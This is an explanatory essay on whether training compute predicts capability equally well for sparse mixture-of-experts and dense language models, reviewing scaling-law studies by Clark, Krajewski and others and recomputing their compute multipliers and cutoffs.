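# Whether training compute predicts capability equally well for sparse and dense language models

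## What training compute measures in dense and sparse models

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a machine-learning model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute has become the standard measure of scale for large language models. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and outsiders can often estimate the amount from a few published numbers. Forecasters extrapolate it, and several laws use a FLOP threshold to identify models that need extra scrutiny.

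People began using training compute to predict capability when most language models were dense. A dense model uses all its parameters (the numbers set during training) on every token, which is a word or part of one. A sparse model, or mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) describes this design as the de facto standard for scaling up language models, with DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss and Kimi-K2 as examples. A sparse model can have ten or more times as many parameters as a dense model that needs the same number of operations. Researchers disagree about how much extra capability this brings for the same compute, with estimates of the difference ranging from less than a factor of 2 to more than 40.

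### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward layers account for most of the parameters and arithmetic (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*), so they are the obvious place to reduce computation. A sparse model replaces the feed-forward layer with a set of experts, each a feed-forward network with its own weights. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues built the sparsely gated layer for an older type of language model in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer simplified it for transformers in *Switch Transformers* (2021), and the formulas below follow their notation closely.

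A token reaches the layer as a vector x, a list of numbers that represents it. The router, a single learned matrix W, multiplies x and produces one score per expert, h(x) = W·x. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights, runs x through those experts alone, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

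y = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts

Suppose there are four experts and the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the output is 0.64 times expert 1's output plus 0.24 times expert 2's output. The model doesn't run experts 3 and 4 on this token, which saves compute. Shazeer and colleagues used layers with thousands of experts and evaluated only a handful per token. Their version removes the unselected experts before the softmax, so the remaining weights still add up to 1 (0.73 and 0.27 in this example). Fedus and colleagues used k = 1.

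Left to itself, the router tends to collapse. Shazeer and colleagues saw it settle on the same few experts for everything, because a favoured expert gets more training, improves, and wins still more tokens. The neglected experts then add to the parameter count and do little else. The usual remedy is a second loss term that penalises uneven routing. Fedus and colleagues use

balancing loss = α · n · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

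where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average weight the router gave it, and α is a small coefficient, 0.01 in their runs. With four experts and perfectly even routing, the sum is 1/4 and the penalty is 0.01. If every token goes to one expert with full weight, the penalty is 0.04. According to *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), a loss of this kind is still the dominant method in large sparse models. The alternative is "loss-free" balancing, which adds a bias to each expert's score before the top-k choice and adjusts it according to how busy the expert has been. Its attraction is that no extra loss interferes with the learning of the main task.

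### Total and active parameters

The active parameters are the weights that process one token: the attention layers, everything else that always runs, and the k chosen experts. The total parameters are all the weights the model stores. In a dense model, the two counts are equal.

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for active and total parameters. In its transformers, a block of width d has 4d² parameters in attention and 9d² in each expert, and one expert handles each token. A block with E experts therefore has 13d² active parameters and (4 + 9E)d² in total. The tables that convert tokens to vectors and back add the same amount to both counts. One configuration has a width of 1,024 and 16 blocks. With a single expert, it is an ordinary dense model with 321 million parameters. With 8 experts it has 1.4 billion parameters in total, and with 32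 it has 5.0 billion, but the active count stays at 321 million.

The activation ratio measures a model's sparsity as the share of it in use on any one token, but papers define that share differently. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, count experts, while Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, count parameters. The 32-expert model above has an activation ratio of 3.1% by experts and 6.4% by parameters, because its attention layers are active on every token. Granularity, which measures how finely the experts are divided, also has more than one definition. A model with many small experts has higher granularity than one with a few large experts and the same active parameters, but the formula of Tian and colleagues gives an expert of a given size half the value that Krajewski and colleagues would give it.

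### The FLOP rule

Multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. A forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. For every matrix this takes two more multiplications of the same size, one to carry the error signal back to the layer below and one to get the change in the weights themselves, so it costs about 4 FLOP per parameter. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the two together:

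training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule was written for dense models, where every parameter is active. It also applies to sparse models because an expert that is idle for a token takes no part in the forward pass and receives no error signal in the backward pass, so it uses no compute for that token.

Take two invented models. One is dense, with 40 billion parameters. The other is sparse, with 400 billion total and 40 billion active. Developers train each on 10 trillion tokens. The cost of either is

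6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the sparse model's total parameters in the formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, ten times the correct figure. The correct figure does not show that the sparse model has 360 billion more parameters than the dense one.

The rule that training compute equals 6 × active parameters × tokens is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues left out the part of attention whose compute rises with context length (the amount of text the model reads at once), because it is small when a model is wide relative to its context. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, checked the rule on sparse models by adding up the compute used by each module. With a context of 2,048 tokens, the totals were close to the rule's estimates at every sparsity level, and closer still for larger models. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts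 Architecture Optimization*, are more critical of the rule. They used a context of 8,192 tokens and fairly small training budgets, and the designs they searched needed 7 to 17 FLOP per active parameter per token. The router can matter as well. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a small model with 1,024 experts per layer had 10% of its parameters in its routers.

Comparing sparse and dense models cancels out errors that affect both equally, but not errors that grow with the number of experts. Research groups also count compute differently. Tian and colleagues count only the forward pass, so a budget they report as 10²² FLOP is about 3 × 10²² under the rule above.

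Even an exact FLOP count does not measure machine time. Sarkar and colleagues distinguish the FLOP a model mathematically requires from the FLOP a cluster can deliver, and note that two designs of the same predicted quality can differ several-fold in training speed. When they fixed only the FLOP budget, their fitted law favoured the sparsest design in the range of their data. When they instead fixed the hardware and time, at four server nodes for five days, the best design was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest one. For a developer limited by cluster time, a FLOP count therefore makes very sparse models look somewhat better than they are.

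### Loss and compute-optimal training

Most of the evidence on dense and sparse models concerns pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token during the main phase of training. Lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 dense models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula that later work has mostly built on. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, it is

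L = c + a/N^α + b/D^β

The constant c is the lowest loss any model can reach, set by the unpredictability of the text. The middle term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the last is the extra loss from limited training. Both shrink slowly as N and D grow because the fitted exponents are small fractions.

For a fixed compute budget C = 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal model is the one with the lowest loss for that budget. It lies between a very large model trained on too little text and a very small one trained on more text than it can use. Its parameter count N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), and its token count D is proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated both exponents at about one half, so a developer with four times the compute should double both the model size and the amount of text. They tested this by training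 Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the compute budget of the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget, and developers often exceed it by a wide margin on purpose, to get a small model that takes little compute to run. The invented dense model, at 250 tokens per parameter, is an example. The invented sparse model has 250 tokens per active parameter and 25 per total parameter, and it is not obvious which figure to compare with the rule.

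Sparse models need a separate fit from dense ones. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that at 10²² FLOP the compute-optimal dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the optimal model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens. (Their dense optimum is about 5 tokens per parameter, so the figure of 20 evidently depends on the setup.) Tian and colleagues also found that the optimum for sparse models shifts towards fewer operations per token and more text. An experiment that trains both kinds on the same number of tokens therefore cannot compare them fairly, which matters for the dispute over whether sparsity helps at scale.

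### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the training compute a dense model needs, divided by what a sparse model needs, to reach the same result:

multiplier = C_dense / C_sparse, at equal loss (or equal score)

Tian and colleagues define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute a sparse model needs to reach the same performance. Other researchers report a speedup or a percentage reduction in FLOP. A 40% reduction means the sparse model needs 0.6 times the dense model's compute, which is an efficiency leverage of 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

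At 10²² FLOP, the coefficients fitted by Ludziejewski and colleagues give a loss of about 2.16 for the best dense model and 2.07 for the best model with 32 experts. The dense model would need about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP to reach 2.07, so a 4% gap in loss corresponds to a compute multiplier of 3.5. The multiplier is large because loss falls slowly with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found loss proportional to about C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so doubling compute lowers it by around 3.4%. For the same reason, a slightly undertuned dense baseline can greatly inflate the multiplier.

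### Four meanings of "equally well"

Dense and sparse models very probably do not follow the same curve of pretraining loss against training compute. Abnar and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues both find that, at a fixed FLOP budget and with no limit on total parameters, sparser models reach lower loss. The two kinds could still follow roughly the same curve for some abilities that loss does not capture. For those abilities, the multiplier would be close to 1, the two invented models would be about equally good, and knowing the architecture would add little to a prediction based on the figure 2.4 × 10²⁴.

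Alternatively, sparse and dense models may follow two loss curves that are a constant factor apart in compute. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is A·C^(−γ), where C is training compute, A differs between the two kinds of model, and γ is the same for both. A dense model then needs (A_dense/A_sparse)^(1/γ) times as much compute as a sparse model to reach the same loss, and this multiplier doesn't depend on C. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses conditions under which adding experts mainly changes constants and not exponents. To compare models by FLOP count, a person would also need to know which ones are sparse and multiply their counts by this constant. If the constant were 3, the hypothetical sparse model would be comparable to dense models trained with three times its compute, or 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A person who didn't know which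 models were sparse would still rank models of the same kind correctly, but could misjudge comparisons between sparse and dense models by up to a factor of 3 in compute.

If the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with scale. It equals a constant times C_sparse^(γ_sparse/γ_dense − 1), which grows with compute if the sparse exponent is larger. If the sparse exponent is smaller, the multiplier shrinks and eventually drops below 1. Even with a sparse exponent of 0.11 and a dense exponent of 0.10, the multiplier rises by about 26% for every tenfold increase in compute and more than triples over five orders of magnitude. Most controlled experiments stop several orders of magnitude short of frontier training runs, so anyone estimating capability from a FLOP count would need to know the architecture and also rely on an extrapolation. A correction measured on small models could be badly wrong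 for large ones, in either direction.

Sparse models might follow their own curve quite well on average but scatter more widely around it, because their designers have to choose how many experts to use, how large to make them and how many to activate. Wan and colleagues argue that rules of thumb about shape work for dense models but not for sparse ones. Three of their sparse designs with almost the same FLOP per token ranged from 5.3 to 10.0 billion total parameters. If sparse models do scatter more, a FLOP count gives a fair central estimate with wide error bars, and narrowing them requires the activation ratio and the granularity, which developers of closed models may not publish. The contrast is easy to overstate, though, because shape also matters for dense models. Kaplan and colleagues regarded it as nearly irrelevant because a 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one,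 but by their own exponent, a 3% difference in loss is equivalent to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. Wan and colleagues also found that the band of near-optimal sparse designs widens as the budget grows, so the scatter may be less of a problem at the frontier than in small experiments.

Wider scatter is compatible with either a constant or a changing ratio between the compute that dense and sparse models need to perform equally well, and researchers disagree about which way the ratio changes. In a 2022 study of models with a fixed number of training tokens, Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage of sparsity shrinks as models grow and that dense models perform better beyond a certain size. Krajewski and colleagues varied training length and expert size, and concluded that the advantage grows. By their fit, a sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense one trained with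 20 times as much, and the ratio passes 40 beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. The comparison may also depend on the ability measured. The main evidence for this comes from Abnar and colleagues, whose sparser models matched denser ones with equal pretraining loss on world knowledge and commonsense reasoning but did worse on reading comprehension. Any advantage of sparse models may also be minor compared with other reasons why two models with the same FLOP count differ, such as their data and post-training.

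## The case that sparsity's advantage shrinks as models grow

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind made the first large-scale effort to describe mathematically how sparse models scale, according to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022). Their paper, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), found that adding experts lowered the loss at every model size they tried, but by less in larger models. When they extended the trend, the benefit eventually reached zero. If they are right, whether a model is sparse or dense matters a lot when comparing small models by training compute, but hardly at all for the very largest.

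### 168 models, one amount of text

Clark and colleagues started from six dense designs with between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In every other block, they replaced the feed-forward network with a layer of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 experts, each as large as the original network. Each token went to a single expert, so the number of active parameters, which they call N, hardly changed as they added experts, while total parameters rose as high as 200 billion. The six sizes and nine expert counts gave 54 sparse models. The team trained this set once with each of three routing methods, and also trained six dense baselines.

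S-BASE uses a learned router of the kind described in the previous section, then adjusts its scores with an algorithm that pushes each expert towards an equal share of the tokens. RL-R trains the router by reinforcement learning, where the action is choosing an expert and the reward is higher when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. HASH has no learned router. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick one. Because these methods differ so much, a pattern common to all three is unlikely to be a quirk of one router.

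Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size, and then measured loss on held-out text. To see how much the loss varied by chance, they repeated some runs with different random seeds. The losses stayed within 0.01 of one another after a short initial period. They treated 0.02 as the smallest meaningful difference.

### The interaction between size and experts

With model size held fixed, loss fell roughly as a power of the number of experts. The exponent, estimated without extrapolation, moved closer to zero as models grew. For S-BASE it was −0.035 at 15 million active parameters, −0.029 at 130 million, −0.024 at 370 million and −0.019 at 1.3 billion, so doubling the number of experts cut the loss by about 2.4% in the smallest model and 1.3% in the largest. Over the same range, the exponent went from −0.033 to −0.016 for RL-R and from −0.031 to −0.015 for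 HASH.

The slope changed almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so Clark and colleagues fitted a law in which the two quantities multiply:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

Here L is the loss, the logarithms are base 10, and Ê is a slightly modified count of experts, explained below. The terms a log N and d make up an ordinary dense scaling law. The term with b gives the effect of experts, and the term with c lets that effect depend on model size.

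Collecting the terms that contain log Ê gives a slope of b + c log N, where b is negative because more experts mean lower loss. If c were zero, multiplying the number of experts by ten would cut loss by the same percentage at every model size. A positive c moves the slope closer to zero by the same small amount each time N grows tenfold. For S-BASE, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, so the slope is −0.027 at 1 billion active parameters, −0.018 at 10 billion and −0.009 at 100 billion.

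Models with many experts start with lower loss, but they also gain less from becoming larger. In separate fits for S-BASE, loss was proportional to model size to the power −0.077 with 4 experts and −0.060 with 512.

Clark and colleagues also fitted a law without the interaction. Its predictions for some losses were off by more than 0.2, ten times the gap they considered meaningful, and it underestimated loss most for large models with many experts. On S-BASE models left out of the fit, the typical error in log loss was 0.0080 without the interaction and 0.0060 with it. Replacing E with Ê lowered the error only slightly more, to 0.0058.

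That replacement is small within the data but matters a great deal for extrapolation. The formula is

1/Ê = 1/(E − 1 + (1/E_start − 1/E_max)⁻¹) + 1/E_max

When E is 1, the right-hand side reduces to 1/E_start, so a dense model has Ê equal to E_start. As E grows without limit, the first fraction vanishes and Ê approaches E_max. For S-BASE, E_start is 1.847 and E_max is 314.5. Between these bounds, Ê follows E for a while and then lags. For example, 64 experts count as about 54, and 512 count as about 195. The lower bound allows for fixed overheads of routing, such as interference from the balancing loss, which make the first few experts worth less than a pure power law would suggest. The upper bound limits how much adding experts can help.

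Clark and colleagues also rewrote the law in terms of the FLOP needed to process an input and the ratio of total parameters to that FLOP. They tested this version on models that sent each token to one, two or four experts, and on models with experts in a quarter, half or all of their feed-forward layers. Each variant needs its own coefficients when the law is written in terms of N and E, but in the new variables the curves nearly coincide, with a slight deviation for the models with the fewest routed layers. So among models trained on the same amount of text, FLOP and total parameters together predicted loss well for both sparse and dense models, but FLOP alone did not. All the experts were full-sized, however, so it's unclear from this result whether FLOP and total parameters are enough when developers also vary granularity.

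### The effective parameter count

The law makes it possible to ask how large a dense model would have to be to match a given sparse one. Clark and colleagues call the answer the effective parameter count, written N̄. To find it, set the loss of a dense model of size N̄ equal to the loss of the sparse model:

a log N̄ + b log E_start + c log N̄ log E_start = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê

The constant d has cancelled. Subtracting the dense model's terms for size N from both sides and dividing through gives

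log(N̄/N) = (log Ê − log E_start) × (b + c log N) / (a + c log E_start)

For S-BASE with 64 experts, the fitted scaling law predicts that a sparse model with 1 billion active parameters has the same loss as a dense model with about 3.1 billion. At 10 billion active parameters the dense equivalent is about 21 billion, and at 100 billion it is about 146 billion. The dense equivalent therefore falls from about 3.1 times the active parameters to 2.1 times and then 1.5 times.

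Because both models train on 130 billion tokens, the N̄/N ratios of 3.1, 2.1 and 1.5 are also compute multipliers. The same calculation gives the following multipliers for other numbers of experts.

| Active parameters | 8 experts | 64 experts | 512 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.0 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| 1 billion | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 10 billion | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

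Only the rows for 100 million and 1 billion parameters fall within the range of sizes that Clark and colleagues trained. With 64 experts, each tenfold increase in size cuts the multiplier by about a third. Small models gain the most from sparsity. In their example, a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts matches a dense model with 55 million.

The multipliers in the table compare models that all trained on 130 billion tokens, so they only approximate the multiplier between compute-optimal models.

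### Where the benefit runs out

The formula for N̄/N gives a ratio of exactly 1 when b + c log N is zero, which happens at

N_cutoff = 10^(−b/c)

Clark and colleagues report that experts no longer help beyond a cutoff of 937 billion active parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH. Their scaling law also implies that a sparse model below the cutoff can never match a dense model above it, however many experts it has.

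People who cite the cutoff as a reason to expect dense models to win at scale go further than Clark and colleagues did. They recommended experts for any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters, the largest size in their main set of runs, and concluded that routing would remain beneficial beyond 900 billion. In a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, also titled *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, they said the decline was very slow and the cutoff was not a fundamental limitation of routing. They expected changes to the training setup, such as training on more tokens, to move the cutoff substantially.

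The cutoff is also extremely sensitive to the coefficients, because their ratio appears in an exponent. Recomputing the cutoffs from the published coefficients, which have three decimal places, gives 1,000 billion for S-BASE, close to 937 billion. But it gives 32 billion instead of 85 billion for RL-R, and 215 billion instead of 83 billion for HASH. Rounding alone can reverse the order of RL-R and HASH, so the exact cutoffs deserve little weight. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that an error in the second decimal place of b would shift the cutoffs by orders of magnitude. The S-BASE cutoff is also about 700 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

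"Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models" tested the trend a little further out with a single RL-R model that had 64 experts and 7 billion active parameters. If b had been weaker by just 0.01, the cutoff for RL-R would have been about 9 billion, and this model should barely have beaten a dense one. It beat the dense baseline by a wide margin. The run used a different batch size and different router settings from the main set, so it can't refine the estimate of b, but it makes a very early cutoff unlikely.

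### Transfer to other text

A compute multiplier measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. Clark and colleagues checked this by evaluating their models on five other datasets without further training. One was LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use the context of a whole passage to predict its last word. The other four, The Pile, C4, WikiText-103 and Curation Corpus, were collections of text.

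The same sparse model, with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts, had quite different dense equivalents depending on the evaluation text. It matched a dense model of 370 million parameters on the original validation text, 284 million on LAMBADA and 535 million on The Pile. These correspond to compute multipliers of 3.4, 2.6 and 4.9, a range of almost a factor of 2 with no change to the model's size or training.

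The interaction coefficient c was positive in all fifteen combinations of dataset and routing method, which is good evidence that, on more than one kind of text, experts help less as models grow. The rate of decline varied widely, though. Dividing the S-BASE coefficients for each dataset gives a cutoff on the order of ten billion active parameters for Curation Corpus and tens of trillions or more for WikiText-103. Even if the law were otherwise right, no single cutoff could describe capability in general.

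These tests provide little evidence about harder abilities. Four of them measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and LAMBADA is also a word-prediction task. Clark and colleagues say transfer deserves separate study, and cite Artetxe and colleagues' finding that the gap between sparse and dense models narrows as models grow, by amounts that vary by task.

### Did the models have enough text?

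The main objection to the claim that sparsity's advantage shrinks is that Clark and colleagues increased model size without increasing training data. They emphasise that their values hold only at 130 billion tokens, and say that the cutoff should rise with more. Soon afterwards, Hoffmann and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, wrote that the fixed token count may underestimate the benefit of experts. Krajewski and colleagues later explained the cutoff this way. In their fit, sparse models need longer training to become competitive and then improve faster. If developers keep enlarging models without adding training data, both architectures end up badly undertrained, and the dense model performs better.

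Sparsity's advantage may shrink as models grow because larger experts have more weights to train on the same small share of tokens. In a dense model, every token trains every feed-forward weight, but with 512 experts and even routing, each expert trains on only about 250 million of the 130 billion tokens.

The objection seems decisive against the cutoff itself. Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, 130 billion tokens suit a dense model of about 6.5 billion parameters. At the S-BASE cutoff of 937 billion active parameters, a model would receive one token for every seven. Nobody with the compute to train a model that large would use so little text, so the cutoff doesn't describe a choice that any developer faces.

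The objection is weaker against the decline that Clark and colleagues measured. Their largest design had 100 tokens per active parameter and their smallest more than 8,000. All of them had plenty of text by the standard for dense models, yet the benefit of experts fell by nearly half between the smallest and the largest. The objection could still hold if what matters is tokens per total parameter, because the sparse models with around 200 billion total parameters had less than one token for each. The main set of runs can't show which ratio matters, because every model in it had the same number of tokens.

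Clark and colleagues ran a small experiment that varied the token count, and they take it as evidence that their analysis, if not its exact numbers, is robust. They trained two more sets of 15-million-parameter HASH models with 1, 64, 128 and 512 experts, one set on about 39 billion tokens and the other on about 520 billion. Going from 130 to 520 billion tokens lowered the dense model's loss by 0.05 and the 512-expert model's by 0.07. The sparse model gained more from the extra text, as expected if the objection is right, but the 0.02 difference is only just at the threshold the team used for a meaningful result.

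The experiment also showed that the expert slope b depends on more than a model's architecture. It changed during training, and it differed between models that had seen the same number of tokens but were at different points in their learning-rate schedules (the plan for shrinking weight updates over a run). A checkpoint from partway through a long run is therefore a poor substitute for a finished short run.

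The token experiment supports Clark and colleagues' warning about their numbers better than it supports their claim of robustness. It used only one model size, so it can't measure the disputed coefficient, c, which describes how the value of experts changes with model size. The team also didn't repeat the test with S-BASE, the method with the highest cutoff. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training all the models on four times as much text would make c smaller or simply make the benefit of experts larger at every size.

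Two later teams varied both model size and training tokens, and both found that the benefit of sparsity still depended on size. In *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models*, Yun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models based on dense designs of 100 to 730 million parameters, with up to 32 experts and between 2.5 and 20 billion tokens. The benefit of additional experts depended on model size, as in Clark and colleagues' law, but was the same at every token count. If so, training on more text would not restore the advantage of large sparse models. However, the token counts cover only a factor of 8 and stop well short of 130 billion, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

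Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a law to a wider range, up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 80 billion training tokens. They let the value of experts vary with both active parameters and tokens, and the fit could have found either effect to be zero or in the opposite direction. Experts again became less valuable as active parameters increased with tokens fixed, but more valuable as tokens increased with active parameters fixed.

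Krajewski and colleagues raise a separate objection about expert size. Every expert in Clark and colleagues' main runs was as large as the dense layer it replaced, and smaller experts may benefit more from long training. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) reports that in 11-billion-parameter models, dividing experts more finely saved a larger share of training steps as runs grew longer. This result compares two sparse designs, so it doesn't show by itself how either would fare against a dense model. It does suggest that the design Clark and colleagues measured makes relatively poor use of extra text.

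Wan and colleagues (2026) treat the diminishing returns as a view that later work has revised, but only the extrapolation needed revision. Three separate teams have found the decline with size at a fixed amount of text, across three routing methods and six kinds of text. Clark and colleagues enlarged their models without adding data, so their experiment could show only the effect that works against experts. A developer with ten times the compute would normally use part of it to train on more tokens. The multiplier then rises if the extra text adds more to the benefit of experts than the extra size takes away, and falls if it adds less.

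## The case that sparsity's advantage is large and grows with the training budget

Two research groups increased the amount of training text along with the training budget, and both concluded that the compute multiplier rises with compute. Krajewski and colleagues, mainly at the University of Warsaw and IDEAS NCBR, estimated a multiplier of 20 for a sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP and over 40 beyond 10²⁵. Tian and colleagues, who build Ant Group's Ling language models, estimated about 7 at 10²² FLOP. If either group is right, a FLOP count understates what sparse models can do, and does so by more as training runs grow. The evidence for an advantage is much better than the evidence about how fast it grows, because both growth rates come from small models.

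### Smaller experts and longer training

Unlike Clark and colleagues in their main runs, Krajewski and colleagues allowed experts to be smaller than the feed-forward layer they replace. They defined granularity, G, as the hidden width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the hidden width of one expert. At G = 1, each token goes to one full-sized expert, while at G = 8, each expert is split into eight and each token goes to eight of the small ones. The active parameters, total parameters and FLOP per token stay the same, apart from those of the router.

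Smaller experts give the model many more ways to process a token. There are 64 ways to send a token to one of 64 full-sized experts, but about 10¹⁷ ways to send it to eight of 512 small ones.

The team trained over 100 sparse models, with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, on 16 billion to 130 billion tokens. They tried granularities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each sparse layer had 64 times as many parameters as the dense layer it replaced. For comparison, they trained dense models with 3 million to 85 million parameters on the same web text. Every run used the same peak learning rate.

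They then fitted this law:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters, excluding the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, and D is the number of training tokens. The law is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with granularity, G, added to the numerator of the size term. The floor, c, should be the same for every architecture because it depends only on the text. G doesn't appear in the text term because raising the token count from 16 to 65 billion lowered the loss by nearly the same amount at every granularity. Without the constant a, the law would predict that a tiny model with infinitely fine experts could reach the lowest possible loss.

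| | a | α | b | β | g | γ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 16.3 | 0.126 | 26.7 | 0.127 | – | – | 0.47 |
| Sparse | 18.1 | 0.115 | 30.8 | 0.147 | 2.1 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The numerator of the sparse size term falls from 20.2 at G = 1 to 18.7 at G = 8. A developer would need almost twice the compute to get the same improvement by making the model larger and training it longer.

Finer experts need more routing compute, because the router scores each expert. Krajewski and colleagues counted 14 FLOP per router weight for each token. In a very small model, the router can use more compute than the finer experts save. On an Nvidia A100 chip, a model with 7 million active parameters reached a given loss sooner with G = 8 than with G = 16. The router's share of the compute shrinks as the model gets wider, so the best granularity rises with the training budget. By their calculation, it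 is 8 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 16 at 2 × 10²⁰ and 64 at 6 × 10²⁴. They concluded that full-sized experts are almost never the best choice.

### Why the fitted curves separate

The gap widens in this fit mainly because β, the exponent on training text, is 0.147 for sparse models and 0.127 for dense ones. Training on ten times as much text cuts the text term by 29% for sparse models and 25% for dense ones. Dense models have a smaller b, but this gives them a lower text term only up to about 1,300 tokens, so the term favours sparse models in any realistic training run.

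The size exponent, α, however, favors dense models. Ten times as many parameters cut the size term by 25% for dense models and 23% for sparse ones. This is unsurprising, since N counts total parameters and a sparse model uses only a few of them on each token.

When a developer splits training compute C optimally between model size and training text, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The combined exponent is 0.0632 for dense models and 0.0645 for sparse ones. This difference makes the multiplier grow by only about 5% for each tenfold increase in compute. Finer experts and the router's shrinking share of the compute add a few more percentage points. Recomputing from the printed coefficients gives a multiplier of about 21 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 25 at 10²² and 32 at 10²⁵.

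The 21 agrees well with the published 20, but 32 falls short of "over 40". Rounding could easily explain the gap, because changing each of the four exponents by half a unit in its third decimal place can put the multiplier near 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere from about 20 to about 50.

Krajewski and colleagues also ran a stability check that affects their conclusion more than they suggest. They refitted the sparse law without the 20% of models with the lowest loss and found the formula almost unchanged. The coefficients moved only a little, α from 0.115 to 0.114 and β from 0.147 to 0.140, but the combined exponent fell to 0.0628, slightly below the dense one. If the dense fit stays as it was, the multiplier is about 18 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 20 at 10²⁵, so the advantage remains large but nearly all of its growth disappears.

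Another set of runs suggests the opposite. For models whose sparse layers had 16 times the parameters of a dense layer, the fitted exponents were 0.124 and 0.169, which imply that the multiplier grows by about 35% with every tenfold increase in compute. The team called this a preliminary study, with fewer runs and shorter training.

### How far the claim extrapolates

The largest runs in the experiment were tiny by current standards. The most expensive had 49 million active parameters and 66 billion tokens. By the usual rule, it cost

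6 × (4.9 × 10⁷) × (6.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The first headline figure, for 10²⁰ FLOP, thus extrapolates to about five times the largest training budget in the data, and the second, for 10²⁵ FLOP, to about 500,000 times. The dense side of the comparison is extrapolated even further, because a multiplier of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP compares a sparse model with a dense model trained with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 100 times more than any dense model in the study received.

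The runs also used far more text relative to model size than the compute-optimal models that the law describes. Every sparse model trained on at least 330 tokens per active parameter, while the smallest optimal model that Krajewski and colleagues list, with 100 million active parameters, would train on 44. When the team resampled their data to estimate the uncertainty in these optimal configurations, the best number of tokens for a model with a trillion active parameters ranged from 5 to 17 trillion.

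Their own reasoning also implies a ceiling on the multiplier. They kept the constant a in the law because they assumed a sparse model is unlikely to beat a dense model with the same total parameters. In their design, a sparse model has 43 times as many total parameters as active ones. If it can at best match that dense model when trained on the same text, the multiplier can't exceed 43, or about 40 once the router's compute is included.

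The fitted curves violate this ceiling's premise. For the largest model in the team's list, the sparse law gives a loss of about 1.36, while the dense law gives 1.40 for a model trained on the same text with the same 43 trillion parameters, all active. This is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation at that scale, but not the advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP.

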